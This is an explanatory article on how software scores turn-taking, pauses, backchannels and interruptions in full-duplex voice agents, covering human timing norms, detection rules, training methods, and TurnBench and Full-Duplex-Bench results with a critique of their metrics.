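# Automatic scoring of turn-taking, interruption and backchannels in full-duplex voice agents

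## What full-duplex conversation is and which events are scored

A full-duplex voice agent is a computer system that converses by speech and can listen while it speaks. The term comes from telecommunications, where a full-duplex line, such as a telephone call, carries both voices at once and a half-duplex line, such as a walkie-talkie, carries one at a time. Most voice assistants have been half-duplex. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as handling one audio stream at a time and switching roles on a signal that the turn has changed. They answer only after deciding that the user has finished talking. Moshi, a full-duplex model from October 2024, processes the user's voice and its own as parallel streams, so it continues to receive the user's audio while it speaks.

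Such an agent can behave well or badly in more ways. It can murmur "mm-hm" while the user tells a story, or stop mid-sentence when the user objects. It can also cut in on someone who has only paused to think. Automatic scoring uses software instead of a human listener to measure this timing from recordings. Developers use the scores to compare agents, and some also use them to train agents.

Scoring works best when the user and the agent are on separate audio channels. In a single mixed recording, software has trouble telling the voices apart when they overlap, and a louder voice can mask a quiet "mm-hm". With separate channels, a program can mark speech and silence on each one independently and then compare the two. Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, do this for every hundredth of a second. At any instant, only one party is speaking, only the other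 is, both are, or neither is. The order of these four states is enough to define most of the events that matter for scoring.

### One conversation on two channels

The invented exchange below, in which a user books a restaurant table, contains each of the events once or more.

| Time (s) | User channel | Agent channel | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.8 | "I'd like a table on Friday" | silence | the user's turn begins |
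| 1.8–2.5 | silence | silence | pause |
| 2.5–3.0 | "for six of us" | silence | the user's turn continues |
| 3.0–3.3 | still speaking | "mm-hm" | overlap, with a backchannel |
| 3.3–4.0 | "by the window" | silence | the user's turn ends at 4.0 |
| 4.0–4.2 | silence | silence | gap |
| 4.2–6.4 | silence | "We have one at seven, and another" | the agent's turn |
| 6.4–7.0 | "Seven is" | "at half past" | overlap, with an interruption |
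| 7.0–7.6 | "perfect" | silence | the user has taken the turn |

A *turn* is a stretch in which one speaker holds the right to speak, including that speaker's own silences. The user's first turn runs from 0.0 to 4.0 seconds. The silence at 1.8 seconds is a *pause* because the same person speaks before and after it, while the silence at 4.0 seconds is a *gap* because the speaker changes. An *overlap* is any period in which both parties speak. The agent's "mm-hm" is a *backchannel*, a short listener response that does not try to take the turn. The user's "Seven is" is an *interruption*, or barge-in, which is speech that starts during the other party's turn and tries to take it.

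Two durations in the table recur throughout the literature. *Response latency* is the time between the end of the user's speech and the start of the agent's reply, here 0.2 seconds. *Stop latency* is the time between the user starting to talk over the agent and the agent falling silent, here 0.6 seconds.

Several of these labels depend on what happens next. Both channels are silent at 2.0 seconds and at 4.1 seconds, and the earlier silence counts as a pause only because the user speaks again afterwards. A scorer can check the rest of the recording, but an agent has to guess during the silence. Interruptions are also labelled by what follows them. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls an interruption successful if the original speaker yields and the newcomer goes on, and failed if the original speaker keeps the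 floor.

Backchannels are harder to score because "mm-hm" and "no, wait" differ in their function in the conversation. Heldner and Edlund treat all speech alike, whatever its function. Their scheme counts the "mm-hm" at 3.0 seconds as an overlap within the user's speech. If the "mm-hm" came at 2.0 seconds, inside the pause, the scheme would count two changes of speaker, each after a gap of 0.2 seconds, and would no longer count the pause. Lin and colleagues separate out backchannels and count anything else the agent says as a takeover.

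Chen and colleagues also name four timing errors, which small changes to the timeline would produce. An inappropriate barge-in would occur if the agent mistook the user's pause for the end of a turn, began its offer at 2.1 seconds, and collided with the user at 2.5. Overly deferential ceding would occur if the user murmured "right" at 5.0 seconds and the agent abandoned its sentence. In both cases the agent reacts too readily. An agent that reacts too little might leave the user waiting several seconds after 4.0 (a delayed turn transition) or talk on through "Seven is perfect" (an ignored interruption). Avoiding one kind of error makes the other more likely. An agent tuned to yield at the first sound from the user will also yield to backchannels, and one that waits longer to be sure the user has finished will answer late.

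### How people time their turns

Scoring an agent's timing requires a standard for good timing, which is usually human conversation. Heldner and Edlund measured the timing of speaker changes in recordings of Dutch, Scottish English and Swedish, counting gaps as positive and overlaps as negative. In all three collections, the most common value was a gap of about 200 milliseconds. About 40% of speaker changes involved overlap, and fewer than 1% had a gap or overlap of 10 milliseconds or less.

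The most common gap between turns is about 200 milliseconds, but gaps vary widely. The standard deviation was 661 milliseconds in the Dutch recordings and 1,182 in the Swedish ones. The mean is lower because overlaps count as negative gaps, and in the Dutch data it was 8 milliseconds. An agent that always answered after exactly 200 milliseconds would sound unlike a person because its timing would never vary.

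The same arithmetic helps reconcile figures from other languages. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages and found that each language's average fell within about 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, list the averages, which range from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish, with English at 236. The averages are for answers to yes-or-no questions, coded from video, and a nod or an audible breath before the first word could count as the start of an answer. Scoring from speech alone would put some of those starts later.

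In *From text to talk*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) timed all 674,223 changes of speaker in a set of two-party conversations in 24 languages. On average, the next turn began 59 milliseconds after the previous one ended, and 46% of turns began in overlap with the one before. They conclude that a machine that switches between listening and talking will be behind about half the time, either answering too slowly or listening again too late to catch an early response. People respond this quickly by planning ahead. According to Levinson and Torreira, preparing even a single word takes about 600 milliseconds, so a listener who replies after 200 milliseconds must have begun preparing while the other person was still talking.

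Overlap is common but brief. In 38 hours of English telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found overlap at 30% of speaker changes, yet both parties spoke at once for only 3.8% of the recorded time. Of 200 overlaps they examined by hand, 73% involved a backchannel or a short token of agreement. A scorer that counted every overlap as an agent error would mostly penalise good listening.

Researchers disagree about whether speakers aim to avoid both gaps and overlaps. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, whose 1974 paper founded the study of turn-taking, held that people minimise both. Heldner and Edlund reply that speakers almost never achieve a perfect join, so it cannot be their target, since practised speakers would hit their target more often. Levinson and Torreira think this standard is too strict, because people do not perceive a gap or an overlap shorter than about 120 milliseconds. They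 add that a speaker caught in an overlap tends to drop out quickly, which suggests that speakers do mind overlapping. Levinson and Torreira's argument seems the better guide for scoring, since differences of a few hundredths of a second in an agent's latency are probably inaudible, even if software can measure them.

Silence alone is a poor sign that a speaker has finished, because pauses tend to last longer than gaps. In the Scottish English recordings, the median pause was 580 milliseconds and the median gap was 470. Pauses also outnumbered gaps, both overall and among silences longer than half a second.

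The usual upper reference point for silence in conversation is about one second, which Jefferson (1989) proposed as a "standard maximum" in *Preliminary notes on a possible metric*. Even before one second, a delay can carry meaning. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with unwelcome answers, such as refusals. In an example they cite, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, then says "Probably not" himself after two seconds of silence.

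The limit is not universal, though. In *Expanded transition spaces*, Gardner and Mushin (2015) studied conversations among elderly speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. In one stretch of talk, most gaps lasted 1.3 to 4.5 seconds, and nobody treated them as a problem. Gardner and Mushin also found long silences between English-speaking couples at home in the evening with nothing in particular to discuss, which suggests the situation may matter as much as culture.

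Backchannels also vary across languages. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld counted the most common response of the "mm-hm" type in samples of English and Korean. It made up 21% of turns in Korean and less than 10% in English. It overlapped other speech 73% of the time in Korean and 39% in English. An agent that backchannels at a rate suited to one language would seem inattentive or overeager in another.

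### From scores to training

Developers can use a timing score to train agents as well as to rank finished ones, either as a reward or as a way of choosing between responses. A *reward* is a number that training is meant to increase. It can come from a fixed rule, such as one point for every pause in which the agent stays silent, or from a *reward model*, a separate machine learning model that estimates how good a response is. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same context, with a label for the better one. In the restaurant example, one response might start at 2.1 seconds and the other at 4.2, with the second marked as preferred. The pair carries less information than a reward because it does not record how much better the preferred response is.

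Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was before training. The procedure then makes the preferred response more probable, relative to that copy, than the rejected one. For a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋, it minimises the loss

$$L = -\log\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

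Here π is the probability that the agent in training assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and β controls how strongly the agent is kept close to the copy. The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start the agent and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one. Because the pairs exist before training starts, the method can use human judgments that took weeks to collect.

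Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works with rewards instead. The agent produces several responses to the same context, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result of that comparison is the response's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where *rᵢ* is the reward of response *i*, μ is the mean reward of the group and *s* is its standard deviation. Suppose the agent tries the restaurant request three times. It cuts into the pause and earns 0.2, it answers after a long silence and earns 0.4, and it answers promptly at the right place and earns 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages are roughly −1.02, −0.34 and +1.36. Training makes the third response more likely and the other two less likely. The late answer loses ground even though its reward was above zero, because it fell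 below the group's mean. A further rule, called clipping, limits how much the agent can gain from changing a response's probability in one update. Chen and colleagues, who give this formula, use it to train a scorer, but the arithmetic is the same for an agent.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between rewards, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, namely −1.22, 0 and +1.22. This is a problem for timing, because three responses that differ only by an inaudible 20 milliseconds, or by an error in detecting where speech began, affect training as much as three that differ widely. If all three earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the comparison.

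Whether timing scores can train agents is an open question, as is where those scores differ from what listeners like. Chen and colleagues argue that the older measures are flawed because counts of pauses and overlaps ignore whether each event was appropriate, and measures of timing accuracy can pass a well-timed reply that makes no sense. They were proposing a replacement, so they had reason to stress these faults, but they also call human ratings costly, inconsistent and hard to collect at scale. Response latency raises both questions. Rewarding short latency pushes an agent towards answering the instant the user stops, but in informal tests at Heldner and Edlund's laboratory, people sometimes found very short gaps before a system's reply highly disturbing.

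## Detecting turns, pauses and backchannels in a recording

Before software can score an agent's timing, it has to convert two channels of audio into a list of events. It finds the speech on each channel, joins stretches that belong together, and labels each one as a turn or a backchannel. Researchers have to choose a threshold for each step, and their choice can change an agent's score a great deal.

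### Finding speech and silence

The usual starting point is voice activity detection (VAD), software that marks when a channel contains speech. A typical VAD program estimates the probability of speech in each short slice of audio and marks the slices where it exceeds a threshold. Roy, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFDB*, a benchmark for ten languages spoken in India, ran one such program at two thresholds on 1,000 hours of conversation. Both runs found the same 285,383 stretches of speech, and the lower threshold added 25,971 more, or 9.1%. Some of the additions were background sounds, and others were faint or noisy speech. The higher threshold could easily miss a soft "mm-hm" that the lower one detects.

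The alternative is a speech recogniser that gives a start and end time for every word. Lin and colleagues use one, so their rules can use word counts as well as durations. Roy and colleagues rely on VAD alone because such recognisers do not exist for every language.

Neither method finds turns directly, because people stop briefly between phrases. Software therefore joins two stretches of speech on the same channel if the silence between them is shorter than a set limit, often half a second. The limit affects how many pauses are counted. In the Turkish conversations of *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), the median pause inside a turn lasted 0.50 seconds, so a half-second limit would erase about half of the pauses.

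The software then sorts the remaining silences into pauses and gaps by who speaks next. Some rules also limit how long a pause can last. Roy and colleagues end a turn at any silence longer than 1.5 seconds, even if the same person speaks next.

### Separating backchannels from turns

Software usually identifies a backchannel by its length. *DuplexChat* (Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari, 2026), a collection of about 415,000 hours of English and Japanese podcast dialogue, adapts a rule from Lin and colleagues and adds a condition on where the sound falls. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026), an English and Japanese benchmark, classifies events in its source recordings by duration alone. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026), a study of meetings, uses a stricter rule that includes a list of 16 permitted expressions.

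| Rule | Joins speech across | Backchannel | Turn or takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | – | under 1 s and fewer than two words | any other speech |
| Nakata and colleagues | under 0.5 s | under 1 s, at most three words, inside the other speaker's turn | 1 s or longer, or more than three words |
| Fukuda and colleagues | up to 0.5 s | up to 0.8 s | over 0.8 s |
| Roy and colleagues | up to 0.5 s | under 1.2 s | over 2 s |
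| *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* | under 0.25 s | up to 1.2 s and three words, on the list, with someone else speaking shortly before and after | any other speech |

An invented ten-second clip shows how much two of these rules can differ. The user says "We missed the last train at midnight" from 0.0 to 2.6 seconds, pauses for 0.8 seconds, then continues from 3.4 to 6.8 seconds with "and every hotel was full. Would you have walked?" The agent makes six sounds, and nobody speaks after 7.5 seconds. For simplicity, the example applies Lin and colleagues' rule to each sound separately.

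| Time (s) | Agent | Where it falls | Lin and colleagues' rule | Nakata and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2–1.5 | "mm-hm" | over the user's speech | backchannel | backchannel |
| 2.7–3.0 | "wow" | in the user's pause | backchannel | no label |
| 3.6–3.9, 4.3–4.7 | "yeah", "right" | over the user's speech | two backchannels | one turn |
| 5.3–5.9 | "oh no" | over the user's speech | takeover | backchannel |
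| 7.2–7.5 | "yes" | after the user's question | backchannel | no label |

The rules give the same label only to "mm-hm". "Yeah" and "right" are 0.4 seconds apart, so Nakata and colleagues' rule joins them into one 1.1-second stretch, which is long enough to be a turn. "Oh no" is one word over the limit in Lin and colleagues' rule. Nakata and colleagues' rule doesn't label "wow" because the 0.8-second pause splits the user's speech into two turns and the word falls inside neither.

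The most serious mistake is that Lin and colleagues' rule counts "yes" as a backchannel, although it is a complete answer to a question. If the agent had not said "oh no", it would have been scored as never taking a turn in the clip. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own rule. They found that GPT Live, a voice model from OpenAI, backchannelled at least as often as people did, but they suspect that some of those sounds were short answers. The meeting study's rule would avoid this mistake because it requires someone else to speak soon after a backchannel, and the user says nothing after "yes".

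Another remedy is to use a rule only to find possible backchannels. *DuplexAct* (2026) then uses a language model to decide whether each one is a real backchannel that lets the user keep the floor.

### How much the rules change the results

Fukuda and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same recordings with both their own method and their version of Lin and colleagues' method. The main metric was the takeover rate, the share of test items in which the agent says more than a backchannel. A good agent has a high takeover rate when the user has finished speaking and a low one when the user has only paused.

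Moshi's takeover rate at the ends of turns was 42.3% by their own method and 95.0% by the other. During pauses, it was 39.8% and 93.0%, respectively. PersonaPlex, a later model based on Moshi, had a takeover rate of about 94% at the ends of turns by either method, but its rate during pauses was 32.5% by the first and 79.7% by the second. The gap between the two agents at the ends of turns was therefore about 52 percentage points by the first method and about 1 point by the second.

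The two methods' results probably differ mainly because each examines a different part of the recording. Fukuda and colleagues count a takeover in a pause only if the agent speaks during that pause. In the other method, speech anywhere in the clip can count, including a greeting before the user has said much. Early speech also distorts latency. Moshi's average response latency was 2.14 seconds by Fukuda and colleagues' method and zero by the other, which replaces negative latencies with zero. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) notes that a backchannel before the end of the user's turn can therefore register as an instant reply.

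Small changes to a threshold seem to matter less. *InteractionBench* (2026), a test of seven voice systems, originally let an agent start up to 50 milliseconds before the user finished. Raising the allowance to 300 milliseconds changed the result for only one system, Moshi, which went from 1 pass in 28 to 3. Permitting short backchannels during pauses had a larger effect, raising PersonaPlex from 21 passes to 25 and from third place to first. With only 28 items, though, the order of the leading systems is uncertain.

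### Comparing averages with human recordings

The earliest automatic measures did not separate backchannels from other overlaps. In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) introduced dGSLM, a model that generates both sides of a telephone conversation directly as sound. They gave it the first 30 seconds of real calls and had it continue each for another 90. They then ran VAD on both channels and counted pauses, gaps, overlaps and stretches of speech bounded by more than 200 milliseconds of silence. The aim was to match the counts from the real continuations of the same calls.

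| Events per minute | Speech stretches | Pauses | Gaps | Overlaps | Naturalness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real continuations | 21.6 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.23 |
| Real calls in the training set | 25.9 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.0 | – |
| Best version of dGSLM | 24.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 3.70 |
| Version with unconnected channels | 17.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| Chain of separate programs | 17.5 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 2.38 |

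The system in the last row, which links a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser, is easy to spot from these statistics. Its speakers alternate strictly, so it has no overlaps or pauses, and listeners found it unnatural.

The version with unconnected channels is harder to detect. It generated each speaker without any information about the other, yet its numbers of pauses and overlaps per minute are closer to those of the real continuations than the best version's are. Its total durations do reveal the problem, with 10.7 seconds of gaps per minute against 4.4 in the real calls. The human standard also varies with the recordings used, so the best version's 10.9 overlaps per minute look excessive compared with the real continuations but about right compared with the training calls.

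Even a perfect match would not show whether any particular silence was appropriate. Suppose one agent answers "What time is it?" after 0.2 seconds and responds to news of a death after 1.2 seconds, while another does the reverse. Both have an average gap of 0.7 seconds, because the calculation ignores the context that makes a long delay considerate after bad news but odd after a simple question.

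When Lin and colleagues tested dGSLM on recordings of people pausing mid-turn, it took over in 93.5% of the clips, although its averages had looked fairly human. This evidence is limited because they had to adapt dGSLM for live conversation, which it was not built for, and their method can count speech outside the pause itself.

Researchers still use these statistics, sometimes without comparing them with those of human dialogue. *NTPP* (2025), which proposes another two-channel speech model, treats a shorter total length of pauses and gaps as a sign of more fluid dialogue. Under Nguyen and colleagues' approach, a shorter total would be an improvement only if it were closer to the human total.

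### Testing detectors against human labels

Researchers need recordings that people have labelled by ear to measure how often a detector is right about individual events. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues published such a set, *TurnBench*, in August 2026. It contains 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors, recorded in separate booths in a professional studio. The 154 dialogues cover six types of conversation, from casual talk to argument and storytelling. The voice-agent company Sesame released the benchmark. In an article on its website, also titled *TurnBench*, Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues argue that fixed rules for backchannels miss how these sounds vary between situations.

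Voice activity detection (VAD) first cut the audio into segments, and three people independently labelled each one. A label was kept if at least two of them agreed on it and placed its start and end within 200 milliseconds of each other. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but about 14% of the annotators' events did not meet these criteria. For those events, the annotators mostly agreed on the timing but disagreed on whether a sound over someone else's speech was a turn, an interruption or a backchannel.

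The benchmark has two tasks. A detector must report when each turn ends, without mistaking pauses for endings, and when a listener interrupts, without reacting to backchannels or noise. It has to decide as the audio arrives and cannot use what happens later. A report counts as correct if it falls between 0.25 seconds before the labelled event and 3 seconds after it. The two main scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

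where *TP* is the number of real events that the detector found and *FN* the number it missed. *FP* is the number of pauses, backchannels or noises that set it off, and *TN* the number that it correctly ignored. Because a report almost 3 seconds late still counts, recall means little without the median latency beside it.

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems, including the seven below.

| System | End of turn: recall / false positives / latency | Interruption: recall / false positives / latency |
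|---|---|---|
| Voice activity projection | 0.845 / 0.055 / 368 ms | 0.945 / 0.107 / 994 ms |
| Loudness threshold | 0.718 / 0.632 / −117 ms | 0.996 / 0.445 / 123 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 0.955 / 0.525 / 282 ms | 0.990 / 0.458 / 184 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, with meaning | 0.303 / 0.018 / 793 ms | 0.484 / 0.271 / 196 ms |
| SmartTurn v3 | 0.752 / 0.047 / 1,017 ms | 0.107 / 0.093 / 159 ms |
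| Gemini 3.1 Live | 0.657 / 0.022 / 1,234 ms | – |
| Moshi | 0.233 / 0.044 / 702 ms | – |

The best of the 14 was voice activity projection, a model that learns from human conversation to predict who will be speaking in the next moments. The systems that respond only to sound and silence found most events but also reacted to around half of the pauses and backchannels. The Turkish study found a similar tradeoff with a fixed waiting time. An agent had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of pauses.

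Interruptions are slow to detect because a backchannel such as "right" and an interruption such as "right, but" begin identically. Voice activity projection takes 994 milliseconds to detect an interruption, and many backchannels are over by then. Eskimez and colleagues consider this too slow. But human speakers in the same recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after a successful interruption began, so an agent that stopped after one second would yield sooner than most of them. People are much faster at the ends of turns. In smooth changes of speaker, the next person started a median of 151 milliseconds before the current turn finished.

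Detection of turn endings has improved quickly since August. By late November 2026, 13 newer systems had passed voice activity projection on Sesame's *TurnBench* leaderboard. Kuroko had the highest recall, 0.983, with a false positive rate of 0.065 and a latency of 619 milliseconds. OpenYap Turn reached a recall of 0.978 at 298 milliseconds, and Nunchi v2 reached 0.959 at 254 milliseconds. The leaderboard's figures for the original systems match their end-of-turn results, so the new scores appear to cover only that task and leave progress on interruptions unknown.

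### What detection errors do to a score

The effect of these errors depends on how common each event is. The TurnBench recordings contain 8,197 turn endings and 4,254 pauses that a detector could mistake for endings. At Kuroko's error rates, a detector would report about 8,060 real endings and 280 false ones, so only about 3% of the endings used in a latency score would be false.

Counts of interruptions are far less reliable. The recordings contain 1,151 clear interruptions, compared with 17,511 backchannels and noises. A detector with the error rates of voice activity projection would catch about 1,090 of the interruptions, a recall of 0.945, but it would also report about 1,870 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of its reports would be wrong.

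The same arithmetic applies to an agent's score. If a share *t* of its sounds over the user's speech are real interruptions, a detector with recall *R* and false positive rate *F* will report a share of

$$tR + (1-t)F$$

An agent with a true share of 10% would appear to have 19%, and one with 30% would appear to have 36%. The ranking would be correct, but the better agent would appear almost twice as intrusive as it is.

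Software that scores a finished recording should do better than this, because it can check whether the other person stopped talking. It still has to handle the sounds on which human annotators disagree. Errors can also change which of two agents ranks higher if they affect one more than the other. Every system that Jiang and colleagues tested on interruptions raised more false alarms in casual conversation, where backchannels are frequent, than in arguments. If neither of two agents ever interrupts, but one says "mm-hm" a hundred times and the other stays silent, a false positive rate of 0.107 would give the first about 11 interruptions and the second none.

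## Full-Duplex-Bench and its four timing tests

To compare agents fairly, we have to label turns and backchannels consistently and test every agent in the same situations. Full-Duplex-Bench, which Lin and colleagues released in March 2025, gives every agent the same 727 clips of user speech and scores how it responds. Many developers of full-duplex agents have since reported scores on it.

The benchmark is a fixed-audio test: the user's side is a recording that keeps playing unchanged whatever the agent says. Software records the agent on a second channel, synchronized with the user's audio.

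### The clips

| Test | Clips | Source | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause handling | 216 and 137 | Candor and synthetic speech | waits for the user to continue |
| Backchannels | 55 | In Conversation Corpus | backchannels where people would, without taking the turn |
| Smooth turn-taking | 119 | Candor | replies promptly |
| User interruption | 200 | synthetic speech | responds promptly to the user's new remark |

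Candor is an 850-hour collection of unscripted English conversations with a separate channel for each speaker. For the pause test, Lin and colleagues looked for turns of at least 5 seconds with no overlapping speech and a pause of 0.4 to 1.0 seconds. For the turn-taking test, they chose exchanges in which each turn lasted more than 4 seconds and the next speaker began within 0.4 seconds, again without overlap. They excluded backchannels from both sets and reviewed the clips by hand. They added 5 seconds of silence to the end of each turn-taking clip so that slow agents had time to answer.

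Because the selected pauses last no more than a second and five seconds of silence follow every finished turn, an agent could pass nearly all the clips in both tests by always waiting 1.1 seconds after the user goes quiet. It would not need to detect whether the user had finished, and only its response latency would be worse.

The backchannel clips come from an experiment in which 118 native English speakers listened to 28.33 minutes of informal American conversation and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever it seemed right. On average, 59 people responded to each turn. Lin and colleagues counted the responses in each 200-millisecond window of audio, which shows where people in general would backchannel rather than where one listener did.

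GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the text of the synthetic clips, and the speech program ChatTTS read it aloud. In the interruption clips, the user speaks, then speaks again about 7 seconds later, and 15 seconds of silence follow. An agent that responds promptly will usually still be answering when the second remark begins, but an agent that has already finished, or has said nothing, can also pass by answering the new remark. The test does not measure stop latency.

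### Takeover rate and backchannel divergence

All four tests use the takeover rate,

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{TO}_i$$

where *N* is the number of clips and TO*ᵢ* is 1 for a takeover in clip *i* and 0 for silence or a backchannel. The published definition allows a backchannel only one word, but Kim (2026), in *DiffuPlex*, reports that the official scripts count a takeover only when the speech lasts at least a second or has more than three words.

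A low takeover rate is good in the pause and backchannel tests, and a high one is good in the turn-taking and interruption tests. An agent that never stopped talking would therefore get a perfect rate in two tests and the worst possible rate in the other two, and a silent agent would do the reverse. The most informative figure is the difference between tests, such as the takeover rate at the ends of Candor turns minus the rate in Candor pauses. This difference is 1 for an agent that takes over at every turn end and never in a pause, and 0 for one that takes over equally often in both.

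The backchannel test also measures timing, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's backchannels and those of the human listeners:

$$\text{JSD}(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{M(i)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q(i)\log_2\frac{Q(i)}{M(i)}$$

Here *P*(*i*) is the share of the agent's backchannels that fall in window *i*, *Q*(*i*) is the share of the human responses that do, and *M*(*i*) is the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 when the timing is identical to 1 when the two have no windows in common. Lin and colleagues say they compute it only for clips in which the agent does not take over. If the agent makes no sound in a clip, they treat its backchannels as spread evenly over every window, to represent an agent that has no information about timing.

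That treatment of silence means a silent agent can score better than one that backchannels when people do. Suppose a clip has ten windows and the human responses are spread evenly over five of them, so that *Q* is 0.2 in each. An agent that makes a single backchannel in one of those five windows has *P* = 1 there, so *M* is 0.6 in that window and 0.1 in the other four. The two sums are 0.74 and 0.48, and the divergence is half their total, 0.61. A silent agent has *P* = 0.1 everywhere, so *M* is 0.15 in the five windows that people used and 0.05 in the rest. Its sums are 0.21 and 0.42, which give a lower divergence of 0.31.

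| Agent's behaviour in the invented clip | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Backchannels in all five windows that people used | 0 |
| Backchannels in three of the five | 0.24 |
| Silence | 0.31 |
| Backchannels in two of the five | 0.40 |
| Backchannels in one of the five | 0.61 |
| One backchannel in a window that nobody used | 1 |

By this measure, an agent would need three well-placed backchannels to score better than a silent one. Most human listeners would presumably make fewer than that in a two-second clip, so a normal listener would score worse than a silent one.

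### The first results

Lin and colleagues tested four systems: dGSLM; Moshi; Freeze-Omni, which connects speech components to an unmodified text language model; and Gemini Live, Google's commercial voice service.

| Measure (better direction) | dGSLM | Moshi | Freeze-Omni | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover in synthetic pauses (low) | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.642 | 0.255 |
| Takeover in Candor pauses (low) | 0.935 | 0.980 | 0.481 | 0.310 |
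| Takeover at ends of turns (high) | 0.975 | 0.941 | 0.336 | 0.655 |
| Response latency, seconds (low) | 0.352 | 0.265 | 0.953 | 1.301 |
| Takeover in backchannel clips (low) | 0.691 | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.091 |
| Backchannels per second (high) | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Backchannel divergence (low) | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.896 |
| Takeover after interruptions (high) | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.891 |
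| Relevance of that reply, 0–5 (high) | 0.201 | 0.765 | 3.615 | 3.376 |
| Latency of that reply, seconds (low) | 2.531 | 0.257 | 1.409 | 1.183 |

Moshi took over in 98% of the Candor pauses and Gemini Live in 31%. Only Gemini Live clearly distinguished pauses from finished turns, with a takeover rate 0.345 higher at the ends of turns than in pauses. The difference was 0.040 for dGSLM and slightly negative for Moshi. Freeze-Omni took over more often in pauses than at the ends of turns, where it answered only a third of the time. GPT-4o rated the replies to interruptions from dGSLM and Moshi, the two fastest systems, as the least relevant.

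The backchannel scores do not fit the published rule for silence. Freeze-Omni produced about one backchannel every 1,000 seconds, so it must have been silent in nearly every clip where it did not take over. Its divergence should be close to the score for silence, but it is 0.997, almost the worst possible. The rule cannot give silence a score that high in clips this short. The 55 clips come from 28.33 minutes of speech, so they average at most 31 seconds, or about 155 windows. Even if every human response in such a clip fell in the same window, silence would score only 0.97, and any spread in the responses would lower that score.

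Later results show the same pattern. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a divergence of 0.980 for GPT-Realtime, an OpenAI voice model that never took over in these clips and rarely backchannelled. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (Soltani and Boulianne, 2026) reports 0.989 for a nearly silent chain of separate programs. Moshi's score of 0.957 in the table is puzzling because the model took over in all 55 clips, which should leave none on which to compute a divergence.

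The official scripts probably differ from the written description, perhaps by scoring silence at or near 1, but this is unclear from the published papers. If silence scores near 1, the incentive is reversed and the measure partly rewards the number of backchannels. Most of the lowest divergences have come from agents that backchannel often.

### Newer results

Agents have improved much on these tests. The table below compares Gemini Live's 2025 scores with those of four newer systems. Chen, He and colleagues published the scores for GPT-Realtime and for their own agent, which they built in about 30 hours of computation by adding small trainable parts to an existing multimodal model. Kim tested a version of PersonaPlex trained with reinforcement learning, and DiffuPlex, which speeds up that version by predicting several moments of conversation at once.

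| System | Takeover in Candor pauses | Takeover at ends of turns | Difference | Response latency (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live (2025) | 0.310 | 0.655 | 0.345 | 1.301 |
| GPT-Realtime | 0.120 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 1.470 |
| Chen, He and colleagues' agent | 0.267 | 0.997 | 0.730 | 0.44 |
| PersonaPlex with reinforcement learning | 0.301 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.124 |
| DiffuPlex, cautious setting | 0.343 | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.173 |

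GPT-Realtime separates pauses from finished turns best, but it is the slowest. Its average latency is longer than any of the selected pauses, so waiting alone might account for much of its success. The other three newer agents are more impressive here because they answer in under half a second and still stay quiet in at least about two-thirds of the pauses.

JSALT's *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*, a collection of 7,997 recorded replies from a 2026 research project, shows an even lower takeover rate in pauses. One fine-tuned version of PersonaPlex took over in none of the synthetic pauses and 0.9% of the Candor ones, but this was because it had gone quiet. It also answered only 24% of finished turns.

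### How scores change without a better agent

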